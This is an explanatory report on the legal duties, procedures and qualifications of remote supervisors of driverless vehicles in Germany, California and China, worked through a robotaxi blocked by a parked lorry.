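# Legal requirements for remote supervisors of driverless vehicles, and what they imply for overseeing AI agents

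## What a remote supervisor of a driverless vehicle is

A remote supervisor is a person outside a driverless vehicle whom the law or a permit makes responsible for assisting the vehicle, stopping it or clearing it to continue. The job is more like a dispatcher's than a driver's. Germany, California and China, among others, allow vehicles on public roads with nobody at the wheel as long as they have a remote supervisor.

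Suppose an empty robotaxi is on its way to a passenger and comes up behind a delivery lorry that has stopped in a narrow street with its hazard lights flashing. To get round it, the car would have to cross a solid centre line, which traffic law forbids. The car stops and sends a request, with camera images, to its operator's control room some miles away. A woman there sees the lorry driver wheeling crates into a shop and approves the way round. The car waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic, then steers itself past the lorry. The exchange takes perhaps half a minute.

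This car runs at Level 4 on the scale of driving automation published by SAE, the American engineering society. At Level 2, the person at the wheel supervises the system constantly. At Level 3, she may do other things but must take over when the system prompts her. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within defined conditions and brings itself to safety when something goes wrong, so nobody has to be ready to take over. If the woman in the control room had been away from her desk, the robotaxi would have stayed behind the lorry and held up traffic, but it could still have avoided a crash without her.

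Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (StVG, 1909), requires the vehicle's equipment to manage the driving task without a driver intervening and without the supervisor permanently monitoring the trip. Lawyers' summaries are sometimes stricter than the Act. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by an international law firm, describes a supervisor who "must monitor the vehicle". A reader could easily take that to mean watching every car constantly, which the Act does not require.

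While it is stopped behind the lorry, the robotaxi is in a minimal-risk condition, which is a stable stop in as safe a place as possible, made when a vehicle cannot or should not go on. The German definition also requires the hazard lights to be on. Under the StVG, a vehicle must put itself into this condition when it could continue only by breaking traffic law, as in the lorry case. It must also do so when it reaches the limits of its abilities or the edge of the area where it may operate, when a technical fault impairs its driving, when someone switches the driving function off, and when the radio link to the supervisor fails or an intruder gains access to it.

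Even a driverless vehicle that can always stop safely may need somebody to get it moving again, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a nuisance and still poses some risk. German rules call for the prompt removal of such a vehicle from the road. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the German digital industry's association Bitkom, objects to this requirement and asks for a workable reading in line with the rules for conventional cars.

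Engineering and law each limit when and where a car can drive itself, and people easily confuse the two limits. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and time of day, for which engineers designed the driving system. The operating area is the set of roads on which an authority has approved the vehicle to drive itself. Thick fog might put a robotaxi outside its design domain on a street inside its operating area. On a clear day, an identical street in the next town, where the robotaxi isn't approved, would be inside its design domain but outside its operating area.

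Germany handles these limits separately, with different applicants and different offices. Under the implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) or AFGBV, the manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for an operating permit, which establishes what the vehicle can handle. The keeper (Halter), the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, then maps a network of streets and submits it for approval, normally to an authority of the federal state. That authority must find that the vehicle, as described in its permit, can manage those streets on its own, that the roads meet its technical needs, and that it will not endanger people appreciably more than ordinary local traffic does. A German approval therefore always covers a particular kind of vehicle in a particular place. To get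 this approval, the keeper must also declare that the staff and equipment for supervision are in place.

The woman in the control room provided remote assistance, which means giving the vehicle information, advice or a new goal while its own system keeps driving. A supervisor who only watches follows the vehicle's position, status or camera images without influencing it, either all the time or only after an alert. If the woman had steered, braked and accelerated the car past the lorry herself in real time, that would have been remote driving.

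The practical difference shows when the connection is slow. A two-second delay to an approval keeps the robotaxi behind the lorry two seconds longer, but the same delay to a steering command means a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres without it. Journalists tend to call both remote drivers and remote assistants "teleoperators", but the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists them separately. In Germany, the vehicle itself carries out any manoeuvre that the supervisor approves or specifies, and it must refuse a specified manoeuvre that would endanger people. The German supervisor is therefore a remote assistant who can also switch the vehicle off.

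### Why lawmakers kept a human

The law requires a person even when a car drives and stops itself, partly because drivers have always had duties besides steering. They also had to obey signs, make sure children wore seat belts, stay at the scene of a crash and give their names to the police. Traffic codes were written for human drivers and address most of their commands to them. Software can take over steering and obeying signs, but that leaves nobody responsible for the other duties.

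For Level 3 vehicles, the German StVG has since 2017 counted as the driver anyone who activates the automated function and uses it to control the vehicle, even if that person is not steering by hand. This definition doesn't work for an empty taxi, because nobody is aboard to be the driver. For Level 4, the legislature therefore divided the driver's duties. The vehicle's equipment has to comply with the rules about driving. The keeper is responsible for the remaining traffic rules and for maintenance, and must guarantee that somebody performs the supervision. The manufacturer has to assess the risks and protect the electronics against attack. The remaining duties go to the technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), whom the StVG defines as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. Because the supervisor must be a natural person, a company can be the keeper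 but not the technical supervisor.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind most European traffic codes, also presupposed that every moving vehicle has a driver. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, wrote in 2018 that automation from Level 3 upwards had until recently been inadmissible, or at least problematic, because it lets the driver attend to other things. A change to the convention, in force for Germany from 23 March 2016, and the Level 3 provisions of June 2017 allowed considerably more automation. The EU had no type approval for fully automated driving systems until August 2022. When the German government sent its driverless bill to the Bundestag in March 2021, it argued that, because there were no harmonised international rules, the national legislature had to set requirements for the people involved as well as for the vehicle.

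The Vienna Convention cannot be the whole explanation, though. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, yet California and the Chinese authorities both kept a human involved.

Practical needs probably matter at least as much. A fire crew blocked by a driverless car needs to speak to someone, and the California DMV now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. A passenger whose car has stopped for no visible reason also needs to speak to someone, and in Germany the supervisor's duties include contacting the passenger. A court reconstructing a crash needs to know whether a person approved the manoeuvre and to be able to question that person. German authorities may therefore obtain the supervisor's name and proof of qualification from the vehicle's keeper.

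A company can meet some of these needs. California's police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation, so a company can receive a traffic ticket. But an individual still has to speak on the line, and under the German scheme an individual must also decide whether the robotaxi may cross the solid line. The statute forbids the vehicle to decide this alone and reserves the decision for a human who has the camera images in front of them. This seems to be the strongest reason for the role, because a car may be able to drive round the lorry and still lack the authority to do so.

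### The rules in Germany, California and China

Germany regulates driverless vehicles through a statute, the StVG, and an ordinance, the AFGBV. The Autonomous Driving Act of 12 July 2021 entered into force on 28 July 2021 and added the sections on driverless vehicles to the StVG. The Library of Congress' short report *Germany* matches those sections to SAE's Level 4. The AFGBV, dated 24 June 2022 and in force since 1 July 2022, supplies the detail on permits, operating areas and staff. The Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a law of 12 May 2026, amended both. The Bundestag had passed it on 26 March, and it also deals with parking and a digital driving licence. In the ordinance, it changed only section 16, on trials, so the rules on supervisors there did not change.

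Two agencies regulate driverless vehicles in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy them on the state's roads. It adopted its present rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others in stages, so a company's obligations depend on the date as well as on its permit. The rules also allow driverless heavy lorries, which the state had previously barred. A company that wants to carry passengers needs separate permits from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the commission let Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, extend its service across 18 counties in August 2026.

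China's national guidelines, issued in November 2023, are a trial version, and city governments add their own rules for the pilot zones where the services run. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the guidelines as *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* and had found no final version by the time it published. They cover buses, taxis, other passenger transport and freight, from Level 3 upwards. Trained safety staff must ride in the vehicle, except in driverless taxis, which staff may monitor remotely, with a limit on how many taxis each person covers. A Chinese remote supervisor thus replaces an employee in the car, whereas a German one takes over part of the driver's job.

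### How widely driverless services run at the end of 2026

Waymo is the clearest case of a driverless service that has moved beyond trials. At the end of October 2026 it operated in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before. In California, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, its busiest month there, or about 51,000 a day. Growth has been uneven, though, with a weak July and August and a third-quarter total 3% below the second quarter's.

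*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports, from the quarterly results of the Chinese search company Baidu, that its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had a "footprint" of 30 cities by October 2026. That count includes cities where Apollo Go is only testing, so it does not show that its cars run without a driver in all 30. The service logged about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, or roughly 21 million miles, compared with the 33.3 million miles that Waymo drove in California. Fully driverless operation is spreading. Orders for it in Shenzhen rose by about 170% on the previous quarter, and Apollo Go doubled its fleet in Dubai, where it already runs commercially without staff aboard.

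Europe is well behind. Germany has had its Act for more than five years, but the services CMS describes are pilots: Level 4 shuttles near Darmstadt in the KIRA project, and trials in Hamburg by Moia, Volkswagen's ride-pooling company. In February 2026, Bitkom urged lawmakers to open the rules to new uses and develop passenger transport law along with them. In London, Baidu and the ride-hailing company Lyft began road trials in the borough of Brent on 28 July 2026 with safety staff in the cars. They hope to remove them during 2027 if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026).

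The Californian filings also include a rare count of how often cars need remote help. According to Hubbard's account of the CPUC data, Waymo's remote team helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the third quarter, which is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 50 seconds or so on average. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, although the number of rides had fallen. The need for help seems to depend on how far the cars drive, whether or not anyone is inside. Since 47.9% of Waymo's Californian miles had no rider, cases like the empty robotaxi behind the lorry are common.

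Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor (relayed in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If each car keeps driving as far as it does now and the number of requests per mile stays the same, the control rooms will receive about five times as many requests.

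## What passes between the vehicle and the supervisor

How much work those extra requests would create depends on what each one requires of the person receiving it. Germany defines that person's job in more detail than California or China. A German driverless car that cannot lawfully continue must stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the car must still check that the manoeuvre is safe before it moves. Germany has a separate ordinance for people who steer vehicles remotely.

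### The blocked lane, step by step

Suppose that the robotaxi behind the lorry is in Germany. In the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text of the StVG, section 1e sets out what the vehicle's equipment must be able to do, and section 1f sets out the supervisor's duties. Applied to the lorry, the two sections produce this sequence:

1. The car drives along the street by itself, and nobody in the control room has to be watching. The car makes every decision.
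2. The car detects that the lorry is blocking the lane and that it could get past only by crossing the solid line. It stops in as safe a place as possible and switches on its hazard lights. This is also the car's decision.
3. The car alerts the supervisor with a light, a sound or some other signal. It proposes a manoeuvre, in this case a path over the line and back into the lane, and sends her camera images and other data. The car decides what to propose, and its manufacturer has largely decided in advance what she will get to see.
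4. The supervisor assesses the proposal. She must approve it if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. This decision is hers.
5. The car waits for a gap and pulls out. It may not go if that would endanger anyone, and it chooses the moment, the speed and the exact line. The car decides again.
6. The car returns to its lane and drives on, and the supervisor has nothing more to do.

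If a passenger had been aboard, the supervisor would also have had to contact them without delay, as she must whenever an occupied car enters a minimal-risk condition.

Both the supervisor and the car's own system must assess a manoeuvre as safe before the car sets off, but either can stop it. The supervisor or anyone sitting in the car can deactivate the driving function at any time, which puts the car into a minimal-risk condition. The supervisor must also deactivate the function immediately if the car signals that she should. This looks like a second line of defence, since the car must already stop by itself when it detects a serious fault.

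Whether her approval makes it lawful to cross the solid line is less clear. According to the Bundestag's papers on the bill, the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, commented in 2021 that the new law left the ordinary rules of the road untouched. So the line still applies to the robotaxi. Yet the procedure exists for cases in which the car could continue only by breaking a rule, so the legislature must have expected supervisors to approve some breaches. The test in section 1f is whether the manoeuvre endangers traffic safety. The section doesn't list which rules a supervisor may or may not set aside. Crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry is an easy case. She has to apply the same test to harder ones, such as driving through a red light that has been stuck for ten minutes, or along a pavement to get round a fallen tree.

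### When the supervisor specifies the manoeuvre

Sometimes the car cannot propose a manoeuvre, for instance because a burst water main has flooded the road and the software cannot work out where the kerb is. In such cases, the Act lets the supervisor specify the manoeuvre herself, perhaps by marking a path on her screen. The car must be able to prompt her in good time, accept her instruction and carry it out by itself.

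If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and go into a minimal-risk condition. The Act requires this check for manoeuvres that the supervisor specifies. An annex to the AFGBV goes further and prohibits the car from carrying out any manoeuvre that would endanger people, including one that it proposed and the supervisor approved. If a child runs out from behind the lorry two seconds after the woman has clicked "approve", the car has current images, whereas she based her approval on older ones.

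The provision requires the car to refuse the supervisor's path only if that path would endanger people. It does not require the car to refuse a path that merely breaks a traffic rule or scrapes a bollard.

The refusal can also strand a car needlessly. A car's software might classify a plastic bag as a small animal or a crouching child and refuse to drive past, even though the supervisor can see it's a bag. Neither the Act nor the ordinance gives her a way to overrule the car from the control room. She can try another path, but if the car refuses that too, someone has to go and fetch it. The legislature seems to have preferred a few stranded cars to a remote override, which a mistaken supervisor or an intruder could also use.

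### Ending a stop

Under section 14 of the AFGBV, the supervisor has to investigate what triggered the minimal-risk condition and whether it was necessary before she may end it and let the car drive on. She also has to document the result. Behind the lorry, this should take seconds, because the camera images show why the car stopped and whether it had to. The rule matters more when a car has stopped for no visible reason. A sensor may be failing, and without an investigation the supervisor could clear the same car repeatedly before anyone looked for the fault.

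Waymo's remote team in California helped stopped cars about 1,760 times a day in the third quarter of 2026. If all those stops met the German definition of a minimal-risk condition, which is uncertain, German supervisors of a fleet that size would have to document about 1,760 findings a day.

If a vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, only the supervisor can get it out of a minimal-risk condition. If the lorry drives off and frees the lane while she is still looking at the images, such a car must wait until she clears it.

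When a defect in the car caused the stop, her approval isn't enough. The car must first drive to its stopping place at walking pace with its hazard lights on. The supervisor must then take over the driving manually until the defect is repaired. The ordinance requires her to do this either from the driving seat or by walking near the car with a remote control, at no more than walking pace and from no more than six metres away. She may also send a qualified colleague. A German operator therefore needs people who can reach its cars quickly as well as people at screens.

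When a stationary car is a danger or an obstruction, the duty to remove it promptly takes precedence over the supervisor's investigation. If a car stops on a tram line, for example, she investigates after it has been removed, using its stored driving data.

### When the connection fails

The Act requires a driverless car to stop when its radio link breaks, even though the car can steer and brake without it. This is probably because nobody in the control room can then deactivate the car or approve its manoeuvres, so in effect it has no supervisor.

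When applying for an operating area, the keeper must therefore show that supervisors can deactivate the cars and approve manoeuvres at any time and anywhere in that area. The keeper might leave out a street because it has a long tunnel without reception. The link must also be encrypted to current standards. The AFGBV's example is TLS 1.3, which also protects ordinary web traffic.

The Act does not define how long an interruption must last to count as a failure. A car would be a hazard if it stopped at every half-second gap, but could go unsupervised for several minutes if it kept driving through longer ones. Presumably the manufacturer and the Federal Motor Transport Authority settle this when the authority examines the vehicle.

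Stopping is sensible for one car, but it could cause trouble across a fleet. If a mobile network failed throughout a city, every car that depended on it would have to stop at about the same time. The supervisors couldn't clear any of them to move, because their approvals would have to travel over the same network. Staff would have to go out to the cars one by one, through streets the cars were partly blocking.

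California leaves more of this to the manufacturer. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its new regulations, a company that wants to test without a driver must continuously monitor the vehicle's status and the link, using a redundant communications network. It must also describe the car's backup systems and capabilities for when the link degrades or fails. These provisions don't require the car to stop, so a company could in principle propose that the car finish its trip.

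### Errors that the vehicle does not detect

Nearly everything that a German supervisor must do begins with a signal from the car. She must assess a manoeuvre once the car has displayed it, deactivate the driving function once the car signals that she should, and deal with status signals when they arrive. She must contact the passengers when the car goes into a minimal-risk condition. While the car reports nothing unusual, section 1f does not require her to do anything, even if the car is driving badly.

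The Act is stricter with the driver of a Level 3 car. She must take over when the system prompts her, and also when it should be obvious to her from the circumstances, such as smoke coming from the bonnet, that the system is no longer fit to drive. Section 1f has no equivalent rule for the technical supervisor. If a supervisor happens to see on a screen that a car is heading for a flooded underpass, she has the power to deactivate it. The section doesn't expressly oblige her to do so, although general rules on negligence might.

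This arrangement works as long as the car detects its own difficulties. Suppose, though, that the paint on the solid line is worn and the software classifies it as a broken line, which cars may cross. The software then treats passing the lorry as lawful, so the car pulls out without stopping or sending a proposal. The supervisor never learns that there was a decision to make, because the procedure went wrong at step 2 and never reached step 4, where she would have used her judgement.

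The car's safety check has the same weakness, because it uses the same sensors and software. If these miss a cyclist beside the lorry, the car will neither brake for him nor reject a manoeuvre that would hit him. The supervisor might well notice him in the camera images, but she will be looking at them only if something else has made the car send a request.

Errors in the other direction do less harm. A car might classify the parked lorry as the last vehicle in a traffic queue and wait behind it without sending a request. It would block the street until a passenger or another motorist complained.

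German law tries to deal with undetected errors before the car goes into service. The equipment must be able to recognise its limits, monitor itself constantly and report any impairment at once. The manufacturer must identify the situations that are hardest for the equipment. During testing, the examiners may deliberately cause faults or put the car in surroundings it was not designed for. Each hazardous scenario the manufacturer identifies must be tested at least in simulation, with three or more variations.

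These measures should work fairly well for a broken sensor or a dirty camera, because the equipment can compare its condition with a known healthy state. They work less well when the software misreads the street with high confidence. A car with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings, but all of them may give a clear view of a worn line that the software then misclassifies. Testing can reveal such errors only if somebody has anticipated the situation or the car happens to encounter it.

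The other remedy is for a person to watch all the time, which German law requires during trials. To get a trial permit for a driverless function, the keeper has to show how an on-site technical supervisor will monitor the vehicle permanently. This requirement ends once the vehicle has its operating permit. The law then relies on the trials and the approval procedure to make errors that the car fails to detect rare enough that constant watching is no longer necessary. That may be reasonable, but a supervisor who waits for signals cannot tell whether these errors are in fact rare.

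People in the street can supply some of the missing signals. California's regulations provide for this through the emergency telephone line and a voice link on the vehicle, which must also connect police and fire crews to remote staff within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilise the car or have it moved as the officials direct. Officials can also send an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave it or stay away. A fire crew that sees a robotaxi approaching its hoses can therefore alert remote staff without waiting for the car to detect its mistake. But these channels help only with errors that an official notices, and officials will probably miss a car that crosses a worn line.

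### Remote assistants and remote drivers in California

The California DMV uses "remote operations support" as an umbrella term for everything a person elsewhere does to keep a car running, including customer support and dispatching. The regulations define two roles within it that affect how the car moves.

The two roles are remote assistant and remote driver, distinguished in the usual way. The assistant helps when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, and can also alert its system that it needs to enter a minimal-risk condition. Anyone who does even part of the driving remotely is a remote driver. A person who works the brake from a control room while the car steers itself is therefore a remote driver, but one who tells the car to stop and lets it do the braking is an assistant.

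A German technical supervisor would count as a remote assistant in California, but the two jobs deal with different problems. In the German procedure, the car stops behind the lorry because it is not allowed to continue, even if it could easily drive round, whereas the Californian definition concerns a car that cannot handle the situation. A Californian assistant might tell the car that the lorry is parked and leave the rest to its software. California's regulations require the system to follow traffic law except where a departure would enhance safety, and the definitions do not reserve such a departure for a human. The definitions also do not include the German requirement that the car check the supervisor's manoeuvre and refuse a dangerous one. A car with a remote assistant is still driving itself, so its collision avoidance should keep working, but a remote driver could override it if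 the company designed the system that way.

California's rules are more specific about emergencies. Remote assistants and remote drivers must be able to immobilise the car, follow instructions from emergency crews, and let an official move the car if it has an override system. During a traffic stop, they may not make the car move unless a police officer tells them to. They must also be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. The German minimal-risk condition requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, which will often be the side of the road, but stopping in the lane is better if an injured person is lying on the verge.

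The company has to explain to the department how it assigns requests to assistants and how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. If it uses remote driving, it must describe which driving tasks it may assign and in what circumstances. Its safety case, the structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, has to set out what triggers a request for assistance, what data the assistant sees, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. Companies in California therefore set out in their own documents much of what the German legislature wrote into the StVG. This makes the procedure easier to adapt to a new kind of vehicle, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to know what a particular company's assistants can do.

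### Remote safety staff in China

China's national guidelines describe the staff's abilities and the operator's duties, but they do not describe any exchange between the person and the car. In CSET's translation, safety officers must know the routes, be skilled at operating the driving system, and be able to take control of the vehicle and handle emergencies in critical situations.

The guidelines make no distinction here between officers in the car and remote ones. An officer in the driver's seat takes control by using the steering wheel and the brake, but the guidelines do not specify whether taking control remotely means driving the car in real time or merely ordering it to stop. Vehicles must record any remote control commands they receive, so some cars are evidently expected to receive them. No national provisions cover proposing or approving manoeuvres, refusing a dangerous instruction,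 or what the car does when the link breaks. A city could fill these gaps, since local authorities may set stricter requirements than the national ones.

The Chinese duties go further than the German ones in one respect. The operator must monitor its vehicles' locations, routes and operation, and promptly correct any illegal or irregular behaviour, whether or not the car sends a request. If a robotaxi misread a worn line and crossed it, the operator would be responsible for noticing and correcting the error. However, position data would probably not reveal a car half a metre over a line, though it would reveal one on the wrong street fairly quickly.

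Operators must also have an emergency plan that divides the tasks, and they must hold regular drills. If a serious hazard means they can no longer guarantee safety, they must suspend the service. The guidelines assign these duties to the company as a whole, so a remote safety officer's share depends largely on the company's plan and its agreement with her.

### Germany's separate rule for remote driving

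The German technical supervisor can approve a path round a lorry, but she may not drive the car round it from her desk. The AFGBV allows manual control only from the driving seat or from within six metres. The transport ministry had to write a separate ordinance for remote driving.

Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport gave its reasons for regulating remote driving separately in a November 2024 draft, the *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024). The rules in the AFGBV assume that a Level 4 system does the driving, so they cannot apply to a car that a person steers from elsewhere. The ministry gave the example of a driverless car that reaches the edge of its operating area. Until then, somebody had to get in to drive it further, but a remote driver could take over instead. The ministry also meant the draft to cover vehicles that can't drive themselves at all, such as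 remotely driven taxis and shared cars. It argued that technical hurdles were keeping operators from making full use of the AFGBV, and that remote driving could prepare the way for driverless services.

The final version is the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), known as the StVFernLV. It covers cars, buses and lorries, took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. According to *Remote Driving*, a page by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), it is the first legal framework for testing remotely controlled vehicles on public roads. Vehicle keepers must commission an independent study of how the vehicles affect traffic and their remote drivers.

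Under the ordinance, the remote driver is legally the driver for as long as she controls the vehicle or is supposed to control it. This makes the law much simpler than for driverless cars, because a driver's duties don't have to be divided among a keeper, a manufacturer and a supervisor. Approval is also simpler. According to the reasoning for the AFGBV, published by the Bundestag, the EU's general approval rules always assume that a vehicle has a driver. A remotely driven car has one, so the keeper can take a vehicle with an ordinary approval, add the remote-driving equipment and apply for a permit for the combination. As with driverless cars, an authority must approve the area of operation.

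The remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time, must follow the rules on driving hours and rest periods, and may not carry dangerous goods.

The largest technical difference is in how much delay the rules allow. The rules for technical supervisors set no numerical limit, since a late approval only prolongs the stop. For remote driving, the Bundesgesetzblatt text limits the sum of two delays to 0.2 seconds: the time from the camera recording an image to the screen showing it, and the time from the driver moving a control to the command reaching the car's steering or brakes. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds.

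If the delay grows, the control station must warn the driver and show her a lower speed. This is the speed at which the car covers no more ground during the longer delay than it would have covered in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

reduced speed = original speed × 0.2 ÷ current delay in seconds

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has to slow to 40. By the same formula, with a two-second delay it would have to slow to 5 kilometres an hour, about walking pace. The control station must also display the current delay, the car's path and its stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before a command takes effect.

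The new ordinance does not change the StVG's sections on driverless cars, so a technical supervisor still has no right to steer. Before the supervisor could drive the robotaxi past the lorry herself, she would also have to qualify as a remote driver, the car would need the additional permit, and the street would have to lie in an area approved for remote driving. Once she took control, she would be the car's driver and would have to obey the solid line like any other motorist.

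## Who may serve as a remote supervisor, and from where

In Germany, a remote supervisor who approves a robotaxi's path around an obstacle must either hold a technical qualification, usually an engineering degree, or act on behalf of somebody who does. In California, a driving licence and company training are enough. Neither place requires the supervisor to be in the same country as the car once it is in regular service. This led to a dispute in the US Congress in 2026, because about half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines.

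### Germany's conditions for the technical supervisor

Under section 13(6) of the AFGBV, in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, a keeper who is a suitably qualified individual may serve as the technical supervisor. Any other keeper, including a robotaxi company, must appoint a natural person who meets the conditions in section 14. The keeper must also provide rooms and computer systems that suit the work.

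Section 14(1) sets four conditions:

1. She has a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, vehicle, electrical, aerospace or aeronautical engineering. A bachelor's degree is enough. The technician's certificate is a vocational qualification that people usually take after an apprenticeship and some time at work.
2. She has successfully completed the manufacturer's training on the vehicle.
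3. She holds a valid driving licence for the vehicle's class. A car licence will do for a robotaxi, but a driverless bus needs a supervisor with a bus licence.
4. She is reliable enough for the duties of the job.

The keeper sends the authority proof of the technical supervisor's reliability: a certificate of good conduct, which covers criminal convictions, her licence record and her record of penalty points. She cannot serve if she has more than three points. Using a phone at the wheel adds one point, and Germany withdraws a licence at eight, so someone caught with a phone four times can still drive legally but cannot be a technical supervisor. If the keeper later replaces her, it must tell the authority without delay and send the same documents for her successor.

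The German industry considers the degree requirement excessive, because most of the work isn't engineering. A supervisor looks at camera images, judges whether a path is safe and talks to passengers. An experienced bus driver or dispatcher can do these things, and an engineering course doesn't teach them.

Other parts of the ordinance lend the objection some support. A master craftsman's examination in vehicle mechanics can qualify someone to be responsible for maintaining a driverless car, but Section 14(1) does not accept it for technical supervisors. The section accepts a degree in aeronautical engineering even if the holder has never worked on a car, but it does not accept a degree in computer science, even if the holder wrote part of the driving software.

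The best argument for the requirement is probably that every minimal-risk condition must be investigated, and someone who understands sensors and brakes is more likely to recognise a failing part. That knowledge matters little when a lorry is plainly blocking the road. A rule that required engineers only for unexplained stops and let other people handle routine approvals would fit the work better. The ordinance comes fairly close to this by allowing the supervisor to use helpers.

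### Helpers and the question of who is answerable

With the keeper's consent, the technical supervisor may have others carry out her duties. Under section 14(2), these helpers need at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade, but no degree. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year in handling the vehicle and in any important changes to it or its driving function. Each course ends with a practical test on simulated faults, and the supervisor must document that the helper passed. Helpers who approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually also need a driving licence for its class.

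So the woman at the screen may well be a former bus dispatcher. She may receive the robotaxi's request, study the images and approve the path over the solid line while the engineer named in the keeper's application is at another desk or off duty.

The ordinance treats the helper as someone the supervisor uses to fulfil the supervisor's own duties. The engineer therefore keeps the duty to assess the manoeuvre, even though she never saw the images. An authority investigating a bad approval can start with a named person, who cannot say that the decision was somebody else's job. But she can really answer only for how she chose, trained and instructed the helper, as a manager would. The liability rules determine whether she, the helper or the keeper would have to pay for an injury.

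Section 14 neither limits how many helpers one engineer may have nor requires her to be on duty while they work. An engineer with five helpers could review most of their difficult decisions, but one with fifty helpers on three shifts could review only a small sample. The authority would then learn little from her name on the application about who was controlling the cars.

The checks on engineers and helpers are also uneven. The helper must pass a practical test every year, while the ordinance sets no interval for repeating the engineer's training. However, the three-point limit expressly covers the engineer, who may rarely approve a manoeuvre herself. Helpers must be "suitable", but the section doesn't specify whether the limit applies to them, and the keeper's application need not include their records. It would make more sense to apply the stricter version of both checks to whoever makes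 the decisions.

### California's permit for remote drivers

California vets remote staff according to whether they drive the vehicle. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the new regulations for trials, covers remote drivers in section 227.38 and remote assistants in section 227.40. Section 228.06 of the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies both sections to vehicles in regular service.

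A remote driver needs an individual permit from the department. The company must give the department her full name, her licence number and the jurisdiction that issued the licence. She must have held a valid licence for the previous three years, with any endorsements the type of vehicle requires. She may have no more than one violation point, and she must not have been the driver at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs in the previous ten years also disqualifies her, as does a licence suspension for that reason.

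These conditions continue to apply after she gets the permit. The company must enrol her in a state programme that alerts employers to changes in a driver's record, and must remove her immediately if she no longer qualifies. It must also explain to the department how it assesses and reduces the risk from fatigue. If she drives heavy commercial vehicles, she must also meet federal standards for commercial drivers, follow the limits on working hours and take part in a drug and alcohol testing programme.

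Remote supervisors first take a foundation course on the driving system, the control tools and the procedure for passing on a problem. The company then trains and assesses them for each type of remote driving task, and they may perform only the tasks for which it has certified them. The company keeps a current list of the tasks each supervisor may perform. It must send the department a new course outline within ten business days of any material change.

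### California's lighter rules for remote assistants

The training and lists for remote assistants are much the same, and assistants are certified separately for each type of request. An assistant certified to check whether a passenger has left a bag on the seat may not suggest a path round a lorry until she has passed the assessment for that too.

A remote supervisor must hold "a valid driver's license" and be an employee, a contractor or someone else the company has authorised. Section 227.40 sets no minimum time for holding the licence and no limit on violation points. The company must record the licence number and where it was issued, but it does not have to enrol her in the alert programme, so it may not find out that she has lost her licence unless it checks.

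The California DMV originally proposed a permit for assistants too, but dropped the idea after receiving comments on the draft. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the permit was meant to give the department closer oversight of people's driving records, and assistants don't drive. The department also said that assistants often join or leave a company, so issuing each one a permit would burden the industry unnecessarily. It kept the record checks for remote drivers because they can do some or all of the driving, like the test drivers who sit in a car during trials.

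The first reason is partly sound, since a clean driving record is better evidence of how a person steers than of how she reads a camera image. It is a less convincing reason for the state not to check assistants individually, because an assistant's advice can still send a car the wrong way. The second reason is that frequent changes of staff make permits expensive to administer, but they also make it more likely that an inexperienced assistant is on duty.

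Many companies set stricter conditions than California does. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, says that the driverless lorry company Aurora requires assistants to have five years of driving history and a clean record, and to pass drug and alcohol screening. Markey's office published Aurora's letter with those of other companies. Tesla requires three years with a US licence, a criminal record check and a drug test. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, has assistants fill in a questionnaire before every shift, with questions about whether they are rested and sober. Companies can relax these policies without asking anyone unless a permit makes them binding.

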